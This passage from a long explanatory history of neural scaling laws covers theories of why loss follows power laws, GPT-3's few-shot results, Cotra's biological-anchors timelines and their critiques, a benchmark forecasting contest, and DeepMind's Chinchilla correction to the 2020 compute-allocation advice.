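|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| 32 million | 3.09 | 3.04 |
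| 1 billion | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| 1 trillion | 1.41 | 1.63 |

Within the range, the curves never differ by much more than 0.05 nats, about the largest variation that Kaplan and colleagues saw between repeated runs, so an excellent fit over three orders of magnitude is not enough to choose between them. At a trillion parameters they differ by 0.22 nats. The second curve predicts the higher loss, although its larger exponent (0.114 instead of 0.076) makes it fall more steeply towards its minimum.

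### Dividing up a surface

Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. Physicists can derive that law from the motion of the molecules, but nobody had a comparable derivation for scaling laws. Several groups have since tried to supply one, though Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarize behaviour without fully explaining what causes it.

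Kaplan worked on one of the earliest attempts. A photograph of a mug has thousands of pixels, but most of the differences between such photographs come from a few quantities, such as the angle, the distance and the light. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, supposed that a trained network represents its inputs as points on a surface with a limited number of dimensions, d, called the data manifold. The network uses its parameters to divide this surface into small regions and makes a simple approximation in each. The argument then has four steps:

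1. If each region has sides of length s, covering the surface takes a number of regions proportional to s^(−d). The number of parameters N grows in the same way.
2. A flat approximation to a smooth curve over a distance s is wrong by about s².
3. For small errors, the loss above its minimum grows as the square of the error, so it is proportional to s⁴.
4. Since s is proportional to N^(−1/d), the loss is proportional to N^(−4/d).

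If the data lie on a two-dimensional surface, four times the parameters halve the sides of the regions the model divides it into and cut the loss by a factor of 16. An exponent of 0.076 corresponds to about 53 dimensions, where the same improvement takes 2^53 times the parameters. On this account, language models improve slowly because text varies in so many independent ways.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the idea by training small networks to imitate other networks with between 2 and 19 inputs. They estimated d separately from the distances between neighbouring points inside the trained networks, and it came out close to 4 divided by the measured exponent. A simple image classifier also fitted quite well, but a small GPT-2 model did not. For GPT-2 they measured a d of at least 90, which gives an exponent of at most 0.044 under the formula. They had argued that 4/d is only a lower limit if the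 data have a simpler structure than the theory assumes, so the GPT-2 result does not refute the theory, but the theory also does not predict the exponent for language. Their method of measuring d was also unreliable above about 20 dimensions.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, found that this argument applies only in some cases. As a developer adds data to a small model, random variation in the sample averages out, and the gap between the loss and the best the model can do shrinks as 1/D. This exponent of 1 does not depend on the subject matter, and they found it across a range of datasets and networks. Widening a network trained on very little data gave the same exponent for width. The dimension of the data matters in the other cases, which are closer to how people train real networks. Extending a curve from one kind of case to the other would give a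 badly wrong forecast.

Their experiments on images support the idea that the exponent comes from the inputs. Merging 100 image categories into fewer, broader ones left the exponent for data unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it strongly. But the relation between the exponent and the measured dimension was less clear on standard image datasets than in artificial tests.

If the manifold account is right, a scaling law with a small exponent should hold over a wide range of model sizes. Sharma and Kaplan argued that the size of the largest model that still follows the law grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The law stops holding when the model approaches the irreducible loss or runs out of data. It could also stop when further improvement depends on extra dimensions along which the data varies so little that smaller models could ignore them. A better network design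 would usually lower the loss without increasing the exponent, as long as it represented the data in the same number of dimensions.

### Skills in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assumed that a model learns separate facts and skills, which they called quanta, and that each is either learned or not. Some quanta, such as common grammatical patterns, help predict a large share of tokens, while others are rarely needed. A model gains most by learning the frequently used ones first.

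Suppose the k-th most useful skill helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)). A model that has learned the first n skills still makes avoidable errors on tokens that need the rest, and the shares for those remaining skills add up to a total roughly proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, so the loss above its minimum falls as N^(−α). The smooth curve is then an average over many small jumps, each from learning one skill.

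The team built an artificial task to show that this can happen. In each of its 500 puzzles, a network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law, so some appeared much more often than others. Networks learned individual puzzles quite suddenly, mostly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell as a power law.

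The pattern is less clear in real language models. In the Pythia models, the loss on a few tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggested that most predictions draw on many skills, though they conceded that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameter changes would help the smallest model predict them better. Many groups corresponded to a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence.

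The sizes of these groups fell with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of 1.08. The team put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measurement is compatible with loss exponents from 0.04 to 0.44, a range that covers nearly every scaling law in this field.

The theory also predicts a smaller exponent for data than for parameters, α/(α + 1) instead of α, because a skill has to appear often enough in the training text. For a parameter exponent of 0.076, that gives 0.071. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095, and Sharma and Kaplan noted that data exponents were almost always slightly larger than parameter exponents. The missing constant makes the comparison inexact, but the disagreement counts against this simple version of the theory.

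For forecasters, this is the most ambitious of the explanations. If it were correct, they could predict when a model would acquire a skill by estimating how often the skill helps to predict the training text. The power law would continue only as long as rarer skills in the text followed the same distribution. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives such a distribution from more basic assumptions, but suggests that networks learn the skills gradually and in parallel, which would make it harder to predict when a model would acquire any one of them.

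### More features than dimensions

A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, in vectors of at most a few thousand numbers. It cannot give each an independent direction, so the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that the errors from this overlap produce the scaling law for model size.

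They trained small networks to compress a long list of features, most of them absent at any one time, into m numbers and then restore it. They used a training setting to control how much the features overlapped. With little overlap, the networks represented the most common features and ignored the rest. The loss then followed a power law only if the frequencies of the features did, much as in Michaud and colleagues' theory. When all the features overlapped, the loss fell as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions.

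The second result follows from geometry. If many vectors of length 1 are spread as evenly as possible through m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them is typically about 1/m. Doubling the width of a model therefore halves the interference, for example from about 0.001 in 1,000 dimensions to 0.0005 in 2,000.

Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of open language models, whose loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent close to 1. The parameter count N grows as the number of layers times the square of the width, so if developers increase depth and width in proportion, N grows as the cube of the width. The loss above its minimum should then fall as N^(−1/3). An exponent of 1/3 is much larger than Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076, but close to the 0.35 that Barkeshli and colleagues obtained when they fitted the results behind the 2022 correction with a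 constant included.

Under this account, changing the training text would barely change the exponent. The law would fail once a model was nearly as wide as the number of features it had to represent, because the vectors would no longer need to overlap. The experiment, though, leaves out the Transformer layers that predict what comes next, so it can explain the loss caused by overlapping vectors but not the loss caused by errors in predicting from them.

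### Random walks

Many theories attribute the power law in the loss to a power law in the data. In a large text, for example, the tenth most common word occurs very roughly a tenth as often as the most common. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the loss can follow a power law without one in the data. They created a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 connections, and generated sequences by moving from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour. All points had a similar number of neighbours, and the influence of earlier steps faded exponentially, so the sequences contained no power law.

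Small Transformers trained to predict the next point followed scaling laws anyway. The loss above its minimum fell as a power law, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The best exponential curve had about 7 times the squared error of the power law for parameters and 24 times for data. An exponential is a fairly weak alternative to test against, but the power laws fit about as well as they did for real text.

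The team then made the data gradually more like language. The exponent for parameters was 0.98 on sequences that reproduced only how often each token follows another. It fell to 0.55 on text generated by a one-layer Transformer, and to about 0.50 on text from a two-layer Transformer and on real web pages. These experiments used small models and passages of 50 tokens.

The random walks show that the loss can follow a power law even when the data does not. The manifold account also seems not to apply, since the separate points in a random network form no obvious smooth surface. But the exponents varied considerably with the data, so the structure of language may still determine how steep the power law is for language models. Power laws could also develop inside the trained neural networks, but the team did not examine this possibility. They suggested that good parameter settings might simply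 be easier to find when training larger models.

A power law in the loss is therefore weaker evidence about the future than it seems. If even a random walk produces one, a power law doesn't establish that the training text contains much more to learn. Barkeshli and colleagues also found that the fitted values often changed with the range of model sizes or data they included, even for language. They suggested that choosing the best training method for each model size might remove the power law for parameters entirely, because small models often fail to learn things that they have enough parameters to represent.

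## GPT-3 and the first forecasts built on scaling, 2020–2022

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. Training it tested Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws far beyond the range of their experiments. The result persuaded some people that they could forecast AI progress by extrapolating computing power, and the first detailed attempts soon followed.

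### A test of the trend

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) describe GPT-3, which has nearly the same design as GPT-2 but with 96 layers and a width of 12,288. They trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages. They sampled more often from the sources they considered best, so training covered Wikipedia about 3.4 times but less than half of the main web collection. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, training took about 3.15 × 10^23 operations, about 4,500 times as many as GPT-1 and roughly twice as many as the Go program AlphaGo Zero.

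The team followed the advice of 2020 and spent most of the compute on size, which left only 1.7 training tokens per parameter. They also trained seven smaller versions, from 125 million parameters up, and several tiny models. The trend across all of these was

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

with C in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used about 3,640 of these, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73 nats. Brown and colleagues saw at most a slight departure from the power law after extending it by two orders of magnitude. GPT-2's perplexity on similar web text was about 10, or 2.30 nats, so the loss had fallen by about a quarter.

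This was good evidence for the laws up to GPT-3's scale. Kaplan and colleagues had calculated that their formulas would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, and GPT-3 was trained with less than that.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Brown and colleagues put a few examples of a task in GPT-3's prompt, the text it had to continue, and left its parameters unchanged rather than fine-tuning it on thousands of labelled examples. Learning from examples in the prompt is called few-shot or in-context learning. Radford and colleagues had done the same for translation with GPT-2. GPT-3's prompt had room for 2,048 tokens, usually enough for 10 to 100 examples.

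The table gives the percentage of correct answers. TriviaQA and Natural Questions test factual knowledge, and LAMBADA tests whether the model can supply the last word of a passage. In the last test in the table, the model must recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n".

| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
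| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| LAMBADA | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Removing inserted symbols | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | – |

The earlier systems for factual questions had learned from labelled questions and could search through millions of documents. GPT-3 had neither advantage.

Shortly before GPT-3, researchers pointed out that doubling a model's size had added only 1.5 points on the LAMBADA benchmark, and concluded that building much larger models was not the way to make progress. On LAMBADA, GPT-2 had often continued a sentence that it should have ended with one word. GPT-3 was given examples with a blank at the end to show that only one word was needed. This format raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points but lowered that of the smallest model by almost 20, so the ability to use examples depended on model size.

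Arithmetic improved most abruptly as the models grew. The 13-billion-parameter version got about half of two-digit additions and subtractions right, and less than a tenth of harder problems. The full GPT-3 got all the two-digit additions right, 80 per cent of three-digit ones and about 25 per cent of four-digit ones. When the team searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions, they found only 17. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was calculating rather than recalling answers.

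None of these scores followed from the scaling law. Brown and colleagues had thought it plausible that in-context learning would improve with size, because it draws on skills stored in the parameters, but they had no curve to predict by how much. The improvement also did not extend to every task. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4 per cent, no better than chance, and it almost never succeeded in reversing the letters of a word. On the SuperGLUE collection of language tests it scored 71.8, slightly above a fine-tuned BERT but well below the record of 89.0.

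*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models (2021)*, a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that scale alone had produced GPT-3's abilities. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

### The scaling hypothesis

The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote the best-known early argument for that expectation, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which first appeared in 2020. It has four main premises:

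1. **Good prediction requires understanding.** A model first learns letter frequencies, which cut the loss from 8 bits per character to about 5, then spelling, then grammar. Later gains are tiny. A model that always refers to a woman called Janelle as "she" beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any reader would notice the difference. The last small reductions in loss therefore require the most knowledge and reasoning.
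2. **Large, varied datasets make shortcuts fail.** A network can memorize a few thousand sums more easily than it can learn to add. Once the text contains enough different sums, learning addition becomes the simpler solution.
3. **The loss is still falling on schedule.** Branwen had expected the curve to bend before 100 billion parameters, and it did not.
4. **There is money to continue.** Branwen put the cost of GPT-3 at about $5 million and that of a model with trillions of parameters at $10 million to $100 million, which governments and large companies could easily afford.

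Branwen drew from these the strong scaling hypothesis: once researchers have a network design that scales, they can get increasingly sophisticated behaviour just by training larger versions on enough varied data.

The first premise is the hardest to turn into a forecast. Perfect prediction might well require understanding, but an affordable reduction in loss need not bring any particular ability. Branwen acknowledged this, noting that the world might not contain enough text or that models might use their capacity on surface details. By the fitted formula, a thousand times GPT-3's compute would lower the loss to 1.24 nats, but Branwen knew of nobody who could say what such a model could do.

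The essay also overstates how much the loss had already fallen. It puts the drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3 at about half, but it compares a figure in bits for GPT-2 with one in nats for GPT-3. The loss actually fell by about a quarter, which slightly helps the argument, since a smaller reduction had brought the same new abilities.

Comparing GPT-3 with people gives Branwen's argument less support. Branwen cited an estimate that people can predict text with a loss of about 0.7 bits per character, and asked how anyone could deny that a model which matched them understood everything. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 nats per token is roughly 0.6 bits per character, at about four characters per token. The texts differ and estimates for people vary widely, but GPT-3 was probably already near the human level at this task while failing most four-digit additions. A model can make up for weak reasoning when predicting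 text with an excellent memory for names, facts and phrasing.

### The sceptics' examples

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in January 2020 that GPT-2 learned which words go together without learning how the world works. That August, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made the same case against GPT-3. In one of their prompts, a thirsty person with a cold has accidentally poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. Marcus and Davis thought that more training data would make GPT-3 better at imitating language without correcting this fault.

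In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued more generally that a system trained only on text has no access to meaning, which they defined as a relation between language and something outside it, such as a speaker's intentions. In their thought experiment, a clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. When one islander asks how to fight off a bear with sticks, the octopus cannot give useful advice because it knows nothing about bears or sticks. Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that no model trained purely on text could solve such problems.

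Anyone who used these examples in 2020 to predict what larger models would be unable to do would have been wrong within a few years. GPT-3 could already add two-digit numbers, and later models answer the questions about the juice and the bear sensibly. This doesn't settle the theoretical dispute, because developers trained many of the later models on images and human feedback as well as text, and famous test questions tend to end up in the training data.

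### Biological anchors

Later in 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report of more than 200 pages that gave dates for the arrival of advanced AI, which Branwen's argument had not. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the foundation had $20 billion, probably most of the money available for AI safety, so its view of the timing mattered a great deal.

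Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much compute this would take with the methods of 2020, using the human brain as evidence that general intelligence is possible. Epoch AI summarized her six estimates, or anchors:

- **Lifetime:** the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, adjusted upward because human designs are usually less efficient than nature.
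- **Evolution:** the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons.
- **Neural network (three versions):** the compute needed to train a network that runs on about as much processing power as a brain. Cotra took the amount of training data partly from scaling laws.
- **Genome:** a network with the processing power of a brain but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

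The three neural-network versions differ in their "effective horizon", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has improved it. A second or so is enough for predicting a word, but months might be needed for running a company, and each training example would then require months of simulated experience. Cotra's short horizon ranged from one second to 17 minutes, the medium from 17 minutes to 12 days, and the long from 12 days to 32 years.

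She then estimated how quickly the required compute would become affordable. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, with a limit to both trends. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the GDP of the richest country.

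A simplified calculation shows how the parts fit together. Suppose that in 2025 a developer spends $1 billion on a run worth 10^27 operations by 2020 standards. Both are round figures chosen for the example. The medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34 operations, 30 million times as many. By 2041:

- prices have fallen by a factor of 2^(16/2.5), or 84
- algorithms have improved by another factor of 84
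- spending has doubled eight times, to $256 billion, which is roughly the limit

Together these multiply effective compute by 84 × 84 × 256, or about 1.8 million. The developer still needs about 16 times more. Falling prices and better algorithms alone increase effective compute by a factor of 1.74 a year, so closing the gap takes another five years, until 2046. The last column gives the results of the same method for the other anchors.

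| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Cotra's weight | Year in the simplified calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 2028 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 2038 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 2040 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2046 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 2057 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2070s or later |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. Adding up the weights of the anchors reached by a given year gives a 5 per cent chance by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2050. Her full model spread each anchor over a wide range and gave 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

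### Criticism and revision

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra's combined estimate of the compute needed spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that she had spent relatively little time on prices, algorithms and spending. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard, but he defended the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as a way to set rough limits on the date.

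Two other criticisms went further. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, did not believe that the brain's computation reveals how much an artificial design will need. If the current approach would take until the 2050s, he expected researchers to find a new one well before then. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model's complexity obscured its dependence on one or two uncertain numbers, chiefly the continuation of Moore's law. He also noted that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers, and that she said she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

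Cotra's assumption about algorithmic progress turned out to matter most. The study she drew on had found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress because she thought general abilities would be harder to improve than a score on one narrow task. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares her assumptions with later estimates by Epoch AI. By those estimates, algorithms had become about 3 times as efficient each year, compared with the 1.3 times she assumed, and effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with her 3.6-fold. Her forecast for spending was close. In the simplified calculation, growth of 10.7-fold a year from 2025 would move the medium-horizon date from 2046 to 2032.

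The retrospective also describes a recalculation with the newer figures that gives 2030. It used a later model by Tom Davidson, which includes AI speeding up its own development, so it isn't a direct correction of Cotra's date. Faster growth in compute also isn't evidence of whether the anchors themselves were right.

Cotra changed her view well before these figures were available. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she gave a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Progress had been faster than she expected, and she had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative. She also thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough. In the simplified calculation, the short-horizon date is 19 years earlier than the long-horizon one.

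Cotra's report assumed that the data needed to train a model grows as N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters. This assumption was based largely on the 2020 scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, according to the discussion under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. By 2022, newer measurements suggested that data should grow in proportion to N, which means considerably more text for very large models.

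Even her original forecast was early compared with those of other models at the time. In a comparison by Epoch AI, three models that relied on historical patterns of innovation or similar reasoning put the chance by 2050 at only 8 to 11 per cent.

### A forecasting contest

*Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022) discusses a forecasting contest that looked only a few years ahead, whereas Cotra's forecast concerned an event decades away. In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley asked forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best published score on four benchmarks at the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark, MATH, consists of competition problems for school students, and the record at the time was 6.9 per cent. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions. The other two tested recognition of actions in videos and recognition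 of images altered to mislead the model.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 (%) | Actual (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| Video recognition | 73.0 | 75.3 |
| Altered images | 70.4 | 66.6 |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the range that forecasters had given a 90 per cent probability. The group had forecast that scores on MATH would reach 52 per cent only in 2025, and Steinhardt himself had thought this surprisingly optimistic.

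The MATH record came from Minerva, a model Google announced on the day the question closed. Had the question closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been too high. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) took three sizes of Google's general language model PaLM and trained them further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. They prompted the models to write out their solutions step by step, then had each model solve every problem many times and took the most common answer. This helps because correct solutions reach the same answer, while wrong ones tend to reach different answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH after each stage.

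| Parameters | PaLM | After technical training | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

On MATH, the smallest model with technical training beat the largest without it. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had correctly warned that accuracy rose so slowly with model size that progress would require better methods. Extrapolating from model size alone would have predicted about 9 per cent. The forecasters failed to anticipate how quickly researchers would find and combine several improvements. On MMLU, by contrast, Chinchilla, a general language model with no special training for exams, set the record.

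Some of the error may be due to the small prizes, about $20 per forecaster per question, and to Hypermind's software, which limited how much uncertainty people could express. But Steinhardt also paid a respected forecasting group about $2,500 for a careful prediction for 2026, and the score of 50.3 per cent reached around the 75th percentile of that forecast four years early.

The forecasts improved once people had seen Minerva. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports a record of 69.6 per cent on MATH by June 2023, close to the middle of the range Steinhardt had predicted a year earlier. He had based his forecast on specific sources of improvement, such as larger models and more mathematical text. In a separate tournament, experienced general forecasters who had not taken Minerva into account gave only a 5 per cent chance of a score above 55 per cent by 2024.

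### Money, people and rival models

Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI in 2019, supplied the computing cluster for GPT-3. OpenAI began selling access to the model in mid-2020. Microsoft licensed the technology that September and invested again in 2021.

Some researchers who had measured the scaling laws left to build large models elsewhere. Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, who had all co-written both the scaling-law paper and the GPT-3 paper, were among the founders of Anthropic in 2021. The company presented itself as focused on safety and raised $124 million that year and $580 million in 2022.

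In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen argued that GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race, because Google and DeepMind had the hardware, money and staff to follow but did not believe in scale. Five months after GPT-3's release, no other model of the same general type had reached a tenth of its size.

Other companies soon trained models as large as GPT-3 or larger. Microsoft and NVIDIA announced a model with 530 billion parameters in October 2021, and DeepMind followed in December with Gopher, which had 280 billion. Both were considerably larger than GPT-3, but their developers had trained them on no more text. In April 2022 Google introduced PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, eight times as many as GPT-3. The next month Meta released a model the size of GPT-3 and let researchers download it.

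## The 2022 correction: dividing compute between model size and data

The developers of Gopher and other very large models in 2021 followed the 2020 advice and used extra compute to make models larger rather than to train them on more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind measured the best balance again in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. They then trained Chinchilla to test this.

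### Three estimates of the best size

The team trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of Kaplan and colleagues' had fewer than 100 million. They used three methods to find the best model size for a given amount of compute:

1. They trained each size of model four times, for lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16, and noted which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute.
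2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. A larger model had to stop after fewer tokens. Plotted against model size, the losses for each budget formed a valley, and its lowest point marked the best size.
3. They fitted a single formula to the final losses from the first two sets of runs.

The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.50 by the first method, C^0.49 by the second and C^0.46 by the third, compared with C^0.73 in the 2020 work. Repeating the second method gave an exponent of 0.50 on another collection of web text and 0.53 on computer code. With an exponent of 0.50, the best use of ten times the compute is to train a model with 3.2 times the parameters on 3.2 times the tokens. The 2020 advice was 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens.

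The formula in the third method has the same form as the one Rosenfeld and colleagues had fitted to much smaller models in 2019:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

### Deriving the best split

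With a fixed budget C = 6ND, a developer who chooses N has also chosen D = C/(6N). The loss above the minimum is then

A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β

The first part falls as the model grows, and the second rises because less compute is left for text. The total is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives the same condition that Rosenfeld and colleagues had found:

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

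Substituting for D and solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, both exponents are one half, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every scale. If β is smaller, extra text reduces its term more slowly, so tokens have to grow faster than parameters to keep the two terms in balance. The split therefore depends on the ratio of α to β, and because both are small, it is sensitive to errors in either.

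For the compute that DeepMind had spent on Gopher, the first method put the best model size at 67 billion parameters, and the third put it at 40 billion. The team chose 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that became the standard rule of thumb. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter. By the first method, a model the size of GPT-3 should be trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, and a model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens and more than 200 times Gopher's compute.

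### Gopher against Chinchilla

Putting the two models into the formula gives these losses, in nats:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Irreducible | From model size | From limited text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text. By the loss formula, cutting the model to a quarter of its size raises the loss by 0.03 nats, and the additional text lowers it by 0.09. Chinchilla used about 17 per cent more compute than Gopher by the rule C ≈ 6ND, but by the loss formula the extra compute accounts for less than 0.01 nats of the difference.

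Scores rose a good deal on most tests despite the seemingly small gain of 0.06 nats. The table gives percentages of correct answers. BIG-bench is a varied collection of tasks, of which DeepMind used 62, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.0 | 67.5 |
| BIG-bench | 54.4 | 65.1 |
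| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| Natural Questions, 5 examples | 24.5 | 31.5 |
| TruthfulQA, 10 examples | 43.7 | 66.7 |
| LAMBADA | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.8 | 81.8 |

On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of 57 subjects and worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. It also used about a quarter of the compute to generate each token, because it had a quarter as many parameters.

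Gopher and Chinchilla are only two runs, and they differ in more than model size and amount of training text. For Chinchilla, DeepMind also switched to a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), changed the tokenizer slightly and stored the parameters more precisely during training. A smaller experiment compared two models trained with the same settings. For 10^21 operations, the recommended size was about 4.7 billion parameters under the 2020 advice and about 2.9 billion under the new advice. DeepMind trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

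### Why the 2020 advice was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their result and that of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and a model does worse if training ends before the rate has come down. Kaplan and colleagues had planned every run for about 130 billion tokens and used the losses partway through as estimates for shorter runs, which made short training look worse than it was. The explanation was plausible, but Hoffmann and colleagues had not shown that this error changes the best split of compute between model size and data. Two studies in 2024 found that it has little effect.

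Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the discrepancy to leaving the vocabulary vectors out of N. The number of parameters in these vectors grows in proportion to the model's width, while the number of other parameters grows roughly as the cube of the width. In DeepMind's family of models, a model with 10 million other parameters has about as many again in its vocabulary vectors. In a model with a billion other parameters, the vocabulary vectors add less than 5 per cent to the count.

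Leaving out the vocabulary parameters raises the exponent, as the derivation above implies. In the smallest models, nearly all parameters belong to the vocabulary, so the true total grows only as the cube root of the parameters that Kaplan and colleagues counted. The size term therefore falls with an exponent of α/3 instead of α when size is measured in counted parameters. With α = 0.348 and β = 0.366 (the corrected values, explained below), the formula for a gives 0.76 instead of 0.51. Pearce and Song simulated models of the sizes used in 2020 and got exponents between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary.

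Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, started from the 2020 method and corrected one feature at a time, using over 900 training runs. These are their exponents for the best model size on one of two web datasets:

| Method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute of the output layer | 0.71 |
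| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate on each run's own schedule | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and other settings to each model, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

(The starting figure is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had reached that number after adjusting for batch size. Their unadjusted exponent was 0.88.)

The warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. In the 2020 experiments it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the ideal length of an entire run for the smallest models, so those models had to train for too long. This inflated the amount of text that seemed best at low compute, so the need for text appeared to grow slowly with compute. The last step in the table reached 0.50 without ever lowering the learning rate, so the schedule was not an essential cause.

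Porian and colleagues attribute less of the error to miscounting than Pearce and Song do, though the effect of each correction probably depends on the order in which the corrections are made. In both accounts, the most important factors distorted results for models with a few million parameters but hardly affected those with a billion. Kaplan and colleagues had extrapolated from a range that included both.

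### An error in the correction

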